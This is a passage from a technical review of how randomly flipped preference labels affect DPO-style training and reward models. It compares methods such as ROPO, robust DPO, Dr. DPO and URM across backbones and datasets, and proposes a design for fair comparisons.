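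The theorem covers only the bounded term, but ROPO trains on the mixture. Setting the mixture's average gradient to zero, with α = 14, gives stopping points of about 98% at 20% flips and 88% at 40%. In theory, ROPO is therefore far less sensitive to flips than DPO, but not immune. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* also classes ROPO as not fully noise-tolerant. The calculation is the same when people really disagree. If 60% of careful labellers prefer one response and no labels are flipped, ROPO still moves the model towards 88%.

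These proofs assume unlimited data and a model that can fit any pattern, so that the best probability can be chosen for each pair separately. They don't show how many pairs ROPO needs or how it behaves when training stops early.

The last two theorems concern the filter. Suppose 60% of people prefer the better response in each of two pairs, one correctly labelled and one flipped. With 30% flips, DPO's loss is sure to be higher on the flipped pair only if the model's probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their optimum. For the bounded term, being within 50 points is enough.

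For any given model, both losses fall steadily as the margin rises, so sorting pairs by either one gives the same order, and the filter would drop the same pairs. The advantage of ROPO's loss therefore has to come from training, where the bounded term drives the margins of correct and flipped pairs further apart.

An experiment with Llama-2-7B on TL;DR supports that. Among the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, about 60% were flipped after ROPO training and about 34% after DPO training. The experiment probably flipped 20% of all pairs, since at 40%, DPO's 34% would be worse than picking pairs at random. If so, dropping the high-loss pairs reduces the share of flipped pairs in the data from 20% to 10% with ROPO and to 16.5% with DPO.

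### Results on three datasets

The datasets were UltraFeedback, TL;DR and Alpaca Comparison, which has 52,000 instructions with responses scored by GPT-4. GPT-4 also judged the results. For the models trained on UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, it compared their answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003. For TL;DR, it compared 500 summaries with the dataset's chosen ones. Each cell gives the win rates at 0, 20 and 40% flips:

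| Backbone and method | UltraFeedback | Alpaca Comparison | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 90.6 / 86.2 / 82.7 | 69.8 / 68.3 / 65.8 | 63.0 / 56.8 / 49.6 |
| Mistral-7B, IPO | 88.4 / 87.3 / 82.9 | 68.7 / 64.6 / 61.7 | 62.0 / 57.0 / 45.2 |
| Mistral-7B, robust DPO | 87.0 / 84.5 / 83.2 | 68.4 / 67.8 / 66.3 | 62.4 / 54.4 / 52.6 |
| Mistral-7B, conservative DPO | 76.3 / 63.6 / 58.9 | 65.1 / 61.6 / 62.1 | 59.4 / 56.6 / 49.4 |
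| Mistral-7B, ROPO | 91.1 / 88.6 / 87.7 | 75.4 / 76.3 / 74.0 | 79.0 / 77.8 / 75.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 60.5 / 56.1 / 54.0 | 51.1 / 46.1 / 44.7 | 56.8 / 42.4 / 35.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, IPO | 59.8 / 55.4 / 50.1 | 51.8 / 50.6 / 49.6 | 54.2 / 50.8 / 51.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, robust DPO | 57.8 / 57.0 / 55.9 | 49.8 / 50.2 / 49.9 | 54.8 / 49.0 / 46.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, conservative DPO | 54.0 / 55.4 / 54.2 | 52.2 / 50.8 / 48.2 | 52.2 / 47.4 / 43.0 |
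| Llama-2-7B, ROPO | 68.9 / 69.4 / 66.7 | 55.9 / 54.4 / 54.5 | 78.8 / 78.0 / 79.2 |

ROPO had the highest score in every column and never lost more than 3.4 points as flips rose from 0 to 40%. The contrast with DPO is greatest on TL;DR, where DPO lost 13.4 points with Mistral and 21.6 with Llama-2.

But ROPO also led on TL;DR with no labels flipped, by 16 points with Mistral and 22 with Llama-2. Liang and colleagues conclude that the datasets already contain many wrong labels. That may explain part of the lead, but ROPO's extra training pairs may also contribute. These pairs contrast the dataset's responses with the model's own, and none of the other methods had them. Giving DPO the same number of self-generated pairs would show how much of the lead comes from the extra data.

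In all six combinations of backbone and dataset, Robust DPO scored below DPO without added flips and above it at 40% flips. This fits the theory that the benefit of Robust DPO outweighs its noisier gradients only when many labels are wrong. Robust DPO also had a tuning advantage, because the researchers chose its assumed flip rate separately for each dataset and flip rate, while DPO kept the settings chosen without flips.

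Conservative DPO's rank depended on the backbone. At 40% flips it did worse than DPO on all three datasets with Mistral and better on all three with Llama-2, though two of these gaps were tiny. A paper that had tested only one of the backbones could have drawn the opposite conclusion about the method. (The formula that Liang and colleagues print for conservative DPO has its two weights reversed, so it would train the model towards the rejected responses. This is probably a misprint, because a model trained that way should have scored much worse.)

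### Which part of ROPO helps

To separate the components, the researchers added them one at a time to DPO, with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback:

| Training | 0% flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| With the bounded term | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| With the bounded term and filter | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| With all three (ROPO) | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

In Liang and colleagues' results at 40% flips, the bounded term added 3.7 points and the filter added 1.7, although they call the filter the most effective part. The new pairs subtracted 0.4 points. Without flips, the bounded term subtracted 1.4 points and the new pairs added 1.6.

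Only the 3.7-point gain exceeds the margin of error, which is about 3.5 points for independent samples of this size. The true margin is somewhat smaller because both models were tested on the same prompts. This ablation gives only weak evidence that the filter and the new pairs help, and it can't explain ROPO's much larger lead on TL;DR, where the new pairs may matter more.

When the researchers also varied the settings, filtering out 20 or 30% of the pairs worked better than filtering out 10%. A smaller α worked better for dialogue and a larger one for summarization, but the differences were small within the range they tried, 6 to 30.

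### Which backbone is more sensitive?

With DPO on UltraFeedback, the answer depends on how one summarises the same four win rates:

| Measure, 0 to 40% flips | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 7.9 | 6.5 | Mistral |
| Log-odds lost | 0.70 | 0.26 | Mistral |
| Share of the win rate lost | 9% | 11% | Llama-2 |
| Share of the lead over 50% lost | 20% | 62% | Llama-2 |

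Mistral lost more percentage points than Llama-2, even though win rates are less sensitive near its starting point of 90.6%. In log-odds, which correct for this, Mistral's loss was nearly three times as large. Llama-2's loss looks larger as a share of its lead over 50% because that lead was so small to begin with.

The log-odds come closest to measuring the loss of quality, provided that the Bradley-Terry model describes GPT-4's choices. The share of the lead measures something different, and it depends on an arbitrary zero, because a win rate of 50% means only that the model matches text-davinci-003 and is unrelated to where either backbone started.

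A better baseline would be each SFT model's win rate, which Liang and colleagues don't report. If Llama-2's SFT model had scored 40%, DPO would have gained 20.5 points without flips, and flipping 40% of the labels would have removed a third of that gain. If the SFT model had scored 50%, the same flips would have removed 62% of the gain.

Mistral lost 1.5 points more than Llama-2, but the margin of error is nearly 6 points, so chance could also account for this difference. The difference in log-odds is less likely to be chance, at 0.44 with a margin of about 0.36. These margins cover only the error from sampling prompts, because the study gives a single score per setting and doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

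On the other two datasets, Llama-2 lost more by all four measures. It lost 6.3 points on Alpaca Comparison against Mistral's 4.0, and 21.6 on TL;DR against 13.4. In log-odds, the losses were 0.25 against 0.18 on Alpaca Comparison and 0.88 against 0.55 on TL;DR. Overall, the results suggest that Llama-2 was more sensitive under these training recipes, except possibly on UltraFeedback. It is harder to establish whether the backbone itself was responsible, since several other things differed.

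### What else differed between the backbones

The exception may come from a single number. Liang and colleagues took Mistral's 90.6% win rate without flips from the published AlpacaEval result of Zephyr-7B-β, another team's DPO model, while the scores at 20% and 40% flips come from their own runs. Part of the 7.9-point drop may reflect the other team's training recipe. If Liang and colleagues' own run without flips had scored 88%, Mistral would have lost 5.3 points, which is less than Llama-2 did. Its loss in log-odds would have been 0.43 instead of 0.70, and the difference between the backbones would have been within sampling error.

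For UltraFeedback, the researchers used the Zephyr team's SFT model for Mistral but made Llama-2's themselves, by fine-tuning on the chosen responses in the preference data. Llama-2 had therefore learned to imitate those responses before DPO began, which could leave DPO less to add. If those responses came from the flipped data, the flips would also have damaged Llama-2's SFT model but not Mistral's. On the other two datasets, the researchers made both SFT models in the same way, so those comparisons between the backbones are fairer.

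The researchers searched five learning rates and two values of β on each dataset without injected flips, then used the best settings at 20% and 40% flips too. The best learning rate was one millionth, and the best β was 0.1 for dialogue and 0.5 for summaries. A backbone can look fragile because its best settings change more as more labels are flipped. Retuning at each flip rate might recover some of the loss, for instance by stopping training earlier.

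**Training length.** Here the study has direct evidence. It reports TL;DR win rates after each of three epochs, and for Llama-2 with DPO they include:

| When the researchers scored the model | 0% flips | 20% flips | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one epoch | 49.0 | 42.4 | 6.6 |
| After three epochs | 56.8 | 39.2 | 17.6 |
| As in the main results | 56.8 | 42.4 | 14.4 |

More training helped DPO without flips but hurt it with 20% flips. With the same backbone and data, DPO therefore looks nearly three times as sensitive to flips after three epochs as after one. The main results combine a third-epoch score without flips and a first-epoch score with 20% flips, apparently because the researchers reported DPO's best epoch in each case. This is a reasonable way to be fair to DPO, but the resulting curve doesn't show the effect of flips at any fixed training length.

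With Llama-2 on TL;DR, ROPO's win rate seems to rise slightly as more labels are flipped, from 78.8% to 79.2%. The 78.8% comes from the third epoch, and the second epoch had reached 82.0%. If we use the best known epoch at each flip rate, the win rate falls by 2.8 points instead, which is still small and within sampling error.

Many researchers save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the backbone and trains only small added matrices. With fewer trainable parameters, a model should be less able to memorise individual wrong labels, so it could look more robust than one trained in full. Liang and colleagues didn't compare the two methods, so their results don't show how large this effect is.

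A bigger model can memorise more wrong labels, but it may also separate good responses from bad ones more clearly, which helps correct labels outweigh wrong ones. These effects oppose each other, so size alone doesn't predict sensitivity to flips. In Im and Li's experiments, the 3-billion-parameter model tolerated flips worst, which suggests that clearer separation matters more than memorisation, at least with short training. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B are about the same size, so size can't explain their results.

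A model that can already tell good summaries from bad ones depends less on the labels. Im and Li's measure, the distance between a model's internal representations of the two kinds of example, would test this, but Liang and colleagues didn't apply it to their backbones. Their results show that the task matters about as much as the backbone. Measured in log-odds, Mistral's loss was three times as large on TL;DR as on Alpaca Comparison, and Llama-2's was more than three times as large. Liang and colleagues suggest that summarization is more sensitive because it is more objective than dialogue, but the two tasks also had different references and different values of β, so the comparison can't confirm that explanation.

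### Newer tests on two backbones

In a revised version of their paper, published in 2025, Liang and colleagues report tests on several model architectures, with four practical kinds of noise as well as random flips. They again find that ROPO's advantage grows as the noise rate rises.

ROPO did less well as a baseline in Xu and colleagues' 2025 experiments, which used flips that depend on the pair. They measured how accurately each model ordered chosen and rejected responses, and all the baselines lost accuracy sharply as the flip rate rose. DPO and SimPO were the most sensitive, while ROPO, robust DPO and conservative DPO showed only "moderate resilience". This doesn't contradict the original study's results for random flips, because the noise and the score were both different, but it suggests that ROPO's nearly flat curves depend on the test conditions.

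The best recent comparison of backbones is in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), which trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B on HH-RLHF and TL;DR. It avoids several of the problems above. The researchers made both SFT models in the same way and trained every model for three epochs with the same learning rate. GPT-5 compared the responses to 1,000 test prompts with those of the backbone's own SFT model, so 50% means no gain from preference training. For DPO, the results were:

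| Backbone and dataset | 0% flips | 20% | 40% | Points lost | Log-odds lost | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 15.6 | 0.93 | 44% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH-RLHF | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 | 17.2 | 0.79 | 68% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 | 16.1 | 0.71 | 73% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 | 19.4 | 0.86 | 81% |

Qwen lost more than Llama on TL;DR by every measure. On HH-RLHF the result again depends on the measure, with Qwen losing more points and a larger share of its gain, but Llama losing more log-odds. Most of these differences are within sampling error, but the gap in the share of the gain lost on HH-RLHF (68% for Qwen, 44% for Llama) is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. That gap could still come from Qwen's smaller initial gain, smaller size or different pretraining, because the study changes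 all of these at once.

The study's main proposal is a loss called UDPO, which is the exact likelihood of a noisy label, apart from a constant. Chowdhury and colleagues had considered this likelihood and rejected it as biased. Like ROPO's bounded term, UDPO reduces the gradient on pairs that the model ranks strongly against their labels. At 40% flips, UDPO beat DPO by 14.8 to 21.1 points across the four combinations. Robust DPO beat DPO by 9.9 to 21.2 points, compared with 0.5 to 10.8 in Liang and colleagues' tests. Longer training at a higher learning rate may have given DPO more time to fit the wrong labels, which would give a corrected loss more room to improve on it.

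The researchers searched for the best assumed flip rate at every noise level, but kept the learning rate and β fixed. They also trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback without injecting flips. Those runs show that UDPO can help larger models, but not whether model size affects sensitivity to flips.

### A design for a fair comparison

To isolate the effect of the backbone, an experimenter should save one set of flips and use it for every model, which removes one source of chance. Nesting the flips would also help, so that labels flipped at 10% stay flipped at 20% and each step of the curve differs from the last only by the added errors. The experimenter should fine-tune each backbone once, on the same data and before flipping any labels, so that the flips affect only preference training.

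The reference should be each backbone's own clean-label DPO model, so that neither backbone benefits from starting out stronger. Comparing the clean-label model with the SFT model as well would show how much the backbone gained from DPO on clean labels. In an invented example, two clean-label models each beat their own 40%-flip versions on 60% of prompts, so the flips lowered both backbones' performance by the same 0.41 log-odds. If one clean-label model beats its SFT model 80% of the time and the other 65%, the flips removed 29% of the first backbone's gain and 66% of the second's. Reporting both the log-odds loss and the share of the gain removed would avoid the UltraFeedback puzzle, because the first measures lost quality and the second measures how much of the benefit of training was lost.

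Each setting, including clean labels, needs several training runs with different seeds. Comparing the clean-label models with one another would show how far a win rate strays from 50% without any flips. With five runs per backbone, the standard deviation of 1.8 points seen in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* would add a margin of about 2.2 points to the difference between two backbones. Limiting the sampling error in that difference to 2 points takes about 4,800 prompts when both win rates are near 50%, six times as many as AlpacaEval has.

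The experimenter should retune the learning rate, β and the number of epochs at every flip rate, with the same tuning budget for each backbone and on prompts outside the test set. Publishing the curve with fixed settings next to the retuned one would be useful. The fixed curve shows the results for someone who doesn't know the labels are bad, and the retuned curve shows how much damage remains after sensible adjustments.

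Experimenters should plot performance across the full range from 0 to 50% flips, because two backbones can lose the same amount by 40% but begin their steep decline at different flip rates. To study the effect of model size, they could use several models from one family, such as Qwen-3 at 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and train them all the same way, either in full or with low-rank adaptation.

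Such a study would take 180 training runs. Two backbones, six flip rates and five seeds require 60, and repeating Liang and colleagues' search over ten combinations of learning rate and β for each backbone and flip rate adds another 120. Testing only 0, 20 and 40% flips would halve the total but leave the steepest part of the curve unmeasured.

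## Reward models trained on flipped labels

In the older procedure, flipped labels distort a reward model, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy (the model or agent that acts) to earn high scores from it. Researchers studied this in simulated robots and video games before studying it in language models. These simulations and games define a true reward, so experimenters can measure exactly how well an agent performs after learning from imperfect labels.

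### Imperfect teachers in simulated control

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without showing them the true reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned a reward from these choices, and the agent learned to maximise it. The network used the Bradley-Terry model, with a clip's reward equal to the sum of the rewards at each step.

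Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a wrong label falls towards zero as the gap in reward widens. Christiano and colleagues argued that people make some mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the answer, so they assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random:

$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + 0.05$$

Christiano and colleagues train their reward model on the assumption that the human answers at random 10% of the time. A random answer is right half the time, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%. The resulting loss is the negative log-likelihood of a noisy label, which Chowdhury and colleagues later considered for DPO. It limits the loss from any one label to −log 0.05, or about 3.0. Christiano and colleagues write that early experiments favoured the adjustment, but they don't remove it in any of their six published ablations, so the size of its effect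 is unknown.

The researchers also compared human labels with error-free labels that a program generated from the true reward. On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human labels worked as well as the same number of error-free labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer error-free labels. If random errors alone explained that 40% gap, the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule would put the human error rate at about 11%. The real rate may have been lower, because the researchers suspected that disagreement between labellers and uneven timing of the labels also contributed. On one robotics task, human labels beat the error-free ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. Each human result comes from a single training run.

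Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, turned this kind of comparison into a benchmark. They replaced the human with a simulated teacher that knows the true reward but can be imperfect in several ways. For two clips of *H* steps, the teacher prefers A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\lambda\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t^A - \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t^B\right]\right)$$

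The constant λ sets how consistently the teacher picks the better clip, and γ sets how much the earlier steps count. There are six teachers, and each imperfect one differs from the Oracle in one respect:

| Teacher | What it does | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with more reward | λ infinite, γ = 1 |
| Stoc | Chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities | λ = 1 |
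| Mistake | Finds the better clip, then sometimes flips the label | 10% flips |
| Skip | Discards the pair if neither clip earns enough reward | Minimum reward above zero |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the two rewards are close | Minimum gap above zero |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip | γ = 0.9 |

The Mistake teacher flips labels at random. Stoc makes errors mainly on close pairs, like the stochastic noise in Google's study. Myopic is wrong whenever the early part of a clip should have decided the comparison, since it counts a reward ten steps before the end at only 35% of its value. Skip and Equal never prefer the worse clip. Equal calls two clips a tie if their rewards differ by less than a tenth of what the current agent earns on average over a clip's length, according to *RIME* (2024), which uses the same teachers.

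Lee and colleagues tested PrefPPO and PEBBLE on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. PrefPPO is their updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, and PEBBLE is a newer method that reuses past experience. They scored the walking tasks by dividing the agent's true return by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward, and the robot-arm tasks by success rate.

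Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, Skip and Equal worked better than the Oracle, possibly because the Oracle's strict choices make the reward model separate clips that are almost equally good. Label smoothing didn't help with wrong labels, which fits the earlier finding that smoothing has the same average effect as flipping more labels.

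In the language-model experiments, 10% random flips usually lowered performance by a few points at most. An agent in simulated control may be more vulnerable because it starts with no useful skills and learns the task only from the reward model, whereas an SFT model can already write sensible answers. Errors can also accumulate, because a distorted reward changes the agent's behaviour and therefore the clips the teacher compares next.

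Stoc may also have done more damage because both algorithms requested labels for pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed. With the Equal teacher, choosing such pairs led to more ties than other ways of choosing, so with Stoc it probably led to more close pairs and therefore more wrong labels. *B-Pref* sets the Mistake teacher's flip rate at 10%, so its main results can't show whether performance falls gradually or suddenly as flips increase.

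### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Language tasks have no known true reward, so researchers often evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which it gives the chosen response the higher score. The held-out labels contain errors too, and the model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong. If its true accuracy is *q* and the test error rate is ε, its measured accuracy is *q*(1 − ε) + (1 − *q*)ε, which is the formula ε + (1 − 2ε)*q* from the discussion of tuning robust DPO. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model has a measured accuracy of 75%.

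| True accuracy | Measured, 0% test errors | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 74% | 65% |
| 70% | 70% | 66% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 58% | 55% |

With 25% test errors, an accuracy of 65% is 60% of the way from chance to the best possible score.

The formula assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the errors in the test labels. If labellers share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, a reward model can learn it from the training labels and match test labels that have the same bias. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, a model that reproduces all of them scores 100%, although a quarter of its judgments are wrong. A score above 75% therefore doesn't prove that fewer than a quarter of the labels are wrong.

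A flip experiment should flip only the training labels and leave the test labels unchanged. Suppose 25% of the dataset's labels are already wrong, and a reward model's true accuracy is 80% at every flip rate. Its score on the original test labels is then always 65%. If the experimenter flips labels in the whole dataset before splitting off the test set, the score drops to 59% at 20% flips and 53% at 40%, although the model's true accuracy hasn't changed.

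A cleaner test set avoids the accuracy ceiling caused by wrong labels, but it may change what accuracy measures. If a large reward model supplies the labels, they are consistent, but accuracy then measures agreement with that model. Keeping only pairs on which several people agreed removes many wrong labels, but it also removes the hardest comparisons, and both changes raise accuracy.

### Accuracy and output quality can diverge

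Even when every test label is correct, accuracy gives equal weight to every pair, while a policy trained on a reward model mainly produces the kinds of response that score highest. Suppose a reward model scores 20 responses to one prompt, which form 190 pairs. If it orders 19 of the responses correctly but scores the worst one highest, it gets 19 pairs wrong. Its accuracy is 90%, but anyone who uses it to choose the best response will get the worst one. Another reward model could always select the best response with an accuracy of about 55%, if it scored that response highest and ordered the other 19 at random.

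The pairs in a test set may also differ from the behavior the policy produces later. Christiano and colleagues trained some reward models on error-free labels, but only for comparisons from the start of training. In the video game Pong, the resulting agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, measured both accuracy and win rate in one flip experiment. Their method, Dr. DPO, changes how DPO combines the losses of different pairs. With *m* as the margin and β′ as a new constant, the loss is

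$$L_{\text{Dr}} = -\beta' \log\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\big]$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over the preference pairs. This loss multiplies each pair's DPO weight by a factor proportional to σ(*m*)^(1/β′), so pairs that are likely mislabeled according to the model count for less. At the default β′ = 1, the weight is proportional to σ(*m*)σ(−*m*), which is the same for margins of 2 and −2. If the model separates a pair by 2, a flipped label therefore gets the same weight as a correct one, whereas DPO gives it 7.4 times as much. With β′ = 1, the loss over the whole dataset also has the same minimum as ROPO's bounded term.

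Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF and flipped up to 40% of the training labels. To measure accuracy, they used DPO's implicit rewards to determine which response the model ranked higher. To measure the win rate, they had GPT-4 compare the model's own answers with the dataset's chosen responses.

| Method | Accuracy, 0% flips | Accuracy, 40% | Win rate, 0% flips | Win rate, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
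| DPO | 63.6 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| Conservative DPO | 63.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| Robust DPO | 64.4 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

All four methods lost 7 to 8 points of accuracy, but DPO's win rate fell by 5.4 points while Dr. DPO's rose by 5.0. Dr. DPO with 40% flips was less accurate than DPO without flips (58.8% against 63.6%) but had a higher win rate (61.7% against 54.4%). Even without flips, robust DPO was slightly more accurate than DPO but had a lower win rate.

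Flipping 40% of the labels is unlikely to improve a model. With 500 test prompts, for example, a rise of 5 points would be within the margin of error. Alternatively, training on the original labels may have moved Dr. DPO too far from the SFT model, which hurt its answers, and the flips may have weakened this effect. Wu and colleagues also compared each method with DPO on MT-Bench, where only Dr. DPO won at both flip rates. This result supports Dr. DPO's lead over DPO, but not the claim that the flips helped it.

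The test scores probably understate how much accuracy fell, because the test labels contain errors. If a quarter of those labels are wrong and the errors are independent of the model's mistakes, DPO's true accuracy fell from about 77 to 60% and Dr. DPO's from about 82 to 68%, twice the measured losses. Correcting for test errors doesn't explain the win rates, though, because it changes every method's accuracy in the same way.

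### From a reward model to a policy

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* evaluates reward models by the responses they select instead of by accuracy. It uses best-of-n sampling with n = 20, in which the SFT model generates 20 responses to a prompt and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. GPT-5 then compares that response with the SFT model's default response.

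Besides the standard loss, label smoothing and the robust correction, they tested their own unbiased reward model (URM) loss. It has the same form as UDPO, with Δ as the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' rewards:

$$L_{\text{URM}} = -\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{1-\hat\varepsilon}$$

Apart from a constant, this is the same likelihood that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. Their 10% of random answers corresponds to *a* = 0.05, while the URM tests used 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, or assumed flip rates of 29 to 44%. Each cell below gives the win rates at 0, 20 and 40% injected flips:

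| Backbone and dataset | Standard loss | Label smoothing | Robust loss | URM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF | 80.0 / 78.3 / 69.7 | 80.7 / 76.1 / 70.1 | 79.9 / 78.3 / 72.4 | 81.4 / 78.9 / 72.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 79.4 / 76.4 / 69.1 | 80.8 / 76.5 / 69.9 | 77.3 / 77.7 / 68.6 | 82.8 / 83.2 / 77.5 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH-RLHF | 63.4 / 55.5 / 43.9 | 64.2 / 56.0 / 46.2 | 65.7 / 62.5 / 52.1 | 67.6 / 61.8 / 58.2 |
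| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 81.3 / 76.2 / 63.3 | 80.4 / 76.6 / 66.4 | 76.8 / 73.6 / 64.7 | 81.5 / 80.0 / 71.6 |

With the standard loss, flipping 40% of the labels lowered Llama's win rate by 10 points on each dataset and Qwen's by 18 to 20. With URM, the drop was 5 to 10 points. At 40% flips, URM beat the standard loss by 2.9 points for Llama on HH-RLHF, which could be chance, and by 8 to 14 points for the other three model and dataset pairs. The study also tested a version of URM multiplied by a constant to keep the gradients large. The two versions' win rates differed by 1.2 points on average and by as much as 2.7, so gaps of that size between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

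In a further test on UltraFeedback without injected flips, robust correction lowered the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 68.9% to 63.6% but raised that of Qwen-3-8B from 54.3% to 63.9%. URM had the highest win rate of the four losses on both backbones, at 72.5% for Llama and 64.6% for Qwen.

The researchers recommend *a* = 0.8 when the flip rate is unknown, because they prove that assuming too high a rate does no harm. The proof assumes that one response in each pair is certainly better. If careful labellers are split 60 to 40, a reward model with *a* = 0.8 treats the minority's labels as mistakes and keeps widening the gap between the two scores. With enough data, this happens for any majority above 56%. The model may still select good responses, but its scores no longer measure how divided people are.

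The study then trained policies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average scores. For Qwen-3-1.7B on HH-RLHF, this allows a direct comparison:

| Reward model and use | 0% flips | 20% | 40% | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, best of 20 | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 | 19.5 |
| Standard loss, GRPO | 55.0 | 54.0 | 48.5 | 6.5 |
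| URM, best of 20 | 67.6 | 61.8 | 58.2 | 9.4 |
| URM, GRPO | 60.3 | 58.7 | 56.5 | 3.8 |

URM beat the standard loss at every flip rate in both tests, so best-of-20 selection correctly predicted which loss would give the better policy. It was poor at predicting how many points the policy would lose to flips. With the standard loss, flips seemed three times as harmful in best-of-20 selection as after GRPO, but GRPO had gained only 5 points over the SFT model with unflipped labels. By 40% flips, the standard reward model's whole advantage had disappeared in both tests.

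GRPO's gain may be small because the researchers sampled only two responses per prompt. The best-of-20 score of 43.9% is also odd, because a useless reward model should choose at random and score about 50%. If the default response came from a more careful decoding method than the 20 samples, random choice would score below 50%. Otherwise, the reward model had learned to prefer worse responses. The study doesn't report the reward models' accuracies, so there is no way to tell whether accuracy would have predicted the policies' performance better or worse than best-of-20 selection did.

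### A third of 300,000 labels wrong

More data can compensate for wrong labels, but most flip experiments keep the number of pairs fixed. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) varied it from 600 to 300,000. A 70-billion-parameter reward model, treated as the ground truth, labelled pairs of responses by Qwen3-4B-Instruct to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels and used them to choose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They then measured how much higher the large model scored the chosen response than a random one.

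They predicted that the improvement grows roughly as

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* limits how far the policy may move from its starting point. The reasoning is that choosing a response is like choosing the largest of many draws from a normal distribution. The expected maximum of *N* draws grows like √(2 log *N*), and *M* comparisons can provide information about at most 2*M* responses.

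For the noisy version, the researchers sampled each label using Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from the large model's scores, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. On test labels sampled the same way, even the large model would be only about 66% accurate.

The predicted curve still fitted well with noisy labels. R², the share of the variation that the curve explains, fell from about 0.99 without noise to between 0.95 and 0.96 for the reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers didn't test noisy labels on their largest reward model, with 4 billion parameters. With noise, a curve proportional to log *M* fitted the 0.6-billion-parameter model slightly better than the predicted √log *M*, but the difference was not significant. The results therefore support slow, roughly logarithmic growth more clearly than the exact formula.

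Aouad and colleagues fitted the height and slope of each curve separately, so a noisy curve could have an R² of 0.95 and still lie far below the clean one. A good fit therefore doesn't mean that the noise did little harm. Their theory allows for such a gap, because noise lowers the gain that they can guarantee but leaves the upper limit on the gain unchanged.

The slow growth suggests why wrong labels may do little harm when data are plentiful. If 33.6% of labels were random flips, the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule would make 300,000 comparisons about as informative as 32,000 clean ones, but √log *M* would fall by only 9%, from 3.55 to 3.22. The actual loss may be smaller, because Bradley-Terry noise mostly affects close pairs, where choosing the wrong response matters less.

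Two features of the experiment limit this reassurance. In the proof, wrong labels average out because every response is compared with many others. With 300,000 comparisons, about 775 responses could each be compared with the other 774. In the experiment, each response appeared in only one pair, so the reward model had to average out the errors by generalising across different responses. The researchers also reported the gain at whichever number of candidates gave the highest true reward. Choosing from too many candidates can lower the true reward, because the top-scoring responses increasingly include ones that the reward model overrates. Someone without access to the true reward wouldn't know how many candidates to use and could lose part of the gain.

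## Flips that are not random

Most of the sensitivity curves so far come from random flips, but people's mistakes follow patterns. Labellers misjudge close calls, tire on long texts and sometimes trust a confident tone. How well a random-flip curve predicts the harm from these errors depends on whether they consistently favour one kind of response.

### Shrinking and turning

Suppose that one response in every pair is more accurate, and in half of the pairs it is also more detailed. Only accuracy should count. A linear model gives accuracy a weight *a* and detail a weight *b*, so its margin for the more accurate response is *a* + *b* if that response is also more detailed and *a* − *b* if it is less detailed. Before any flips, labellers choose the more accurate response 95% of the time in both cases. The log-odds of each share give the margins, and from these follow the weights:

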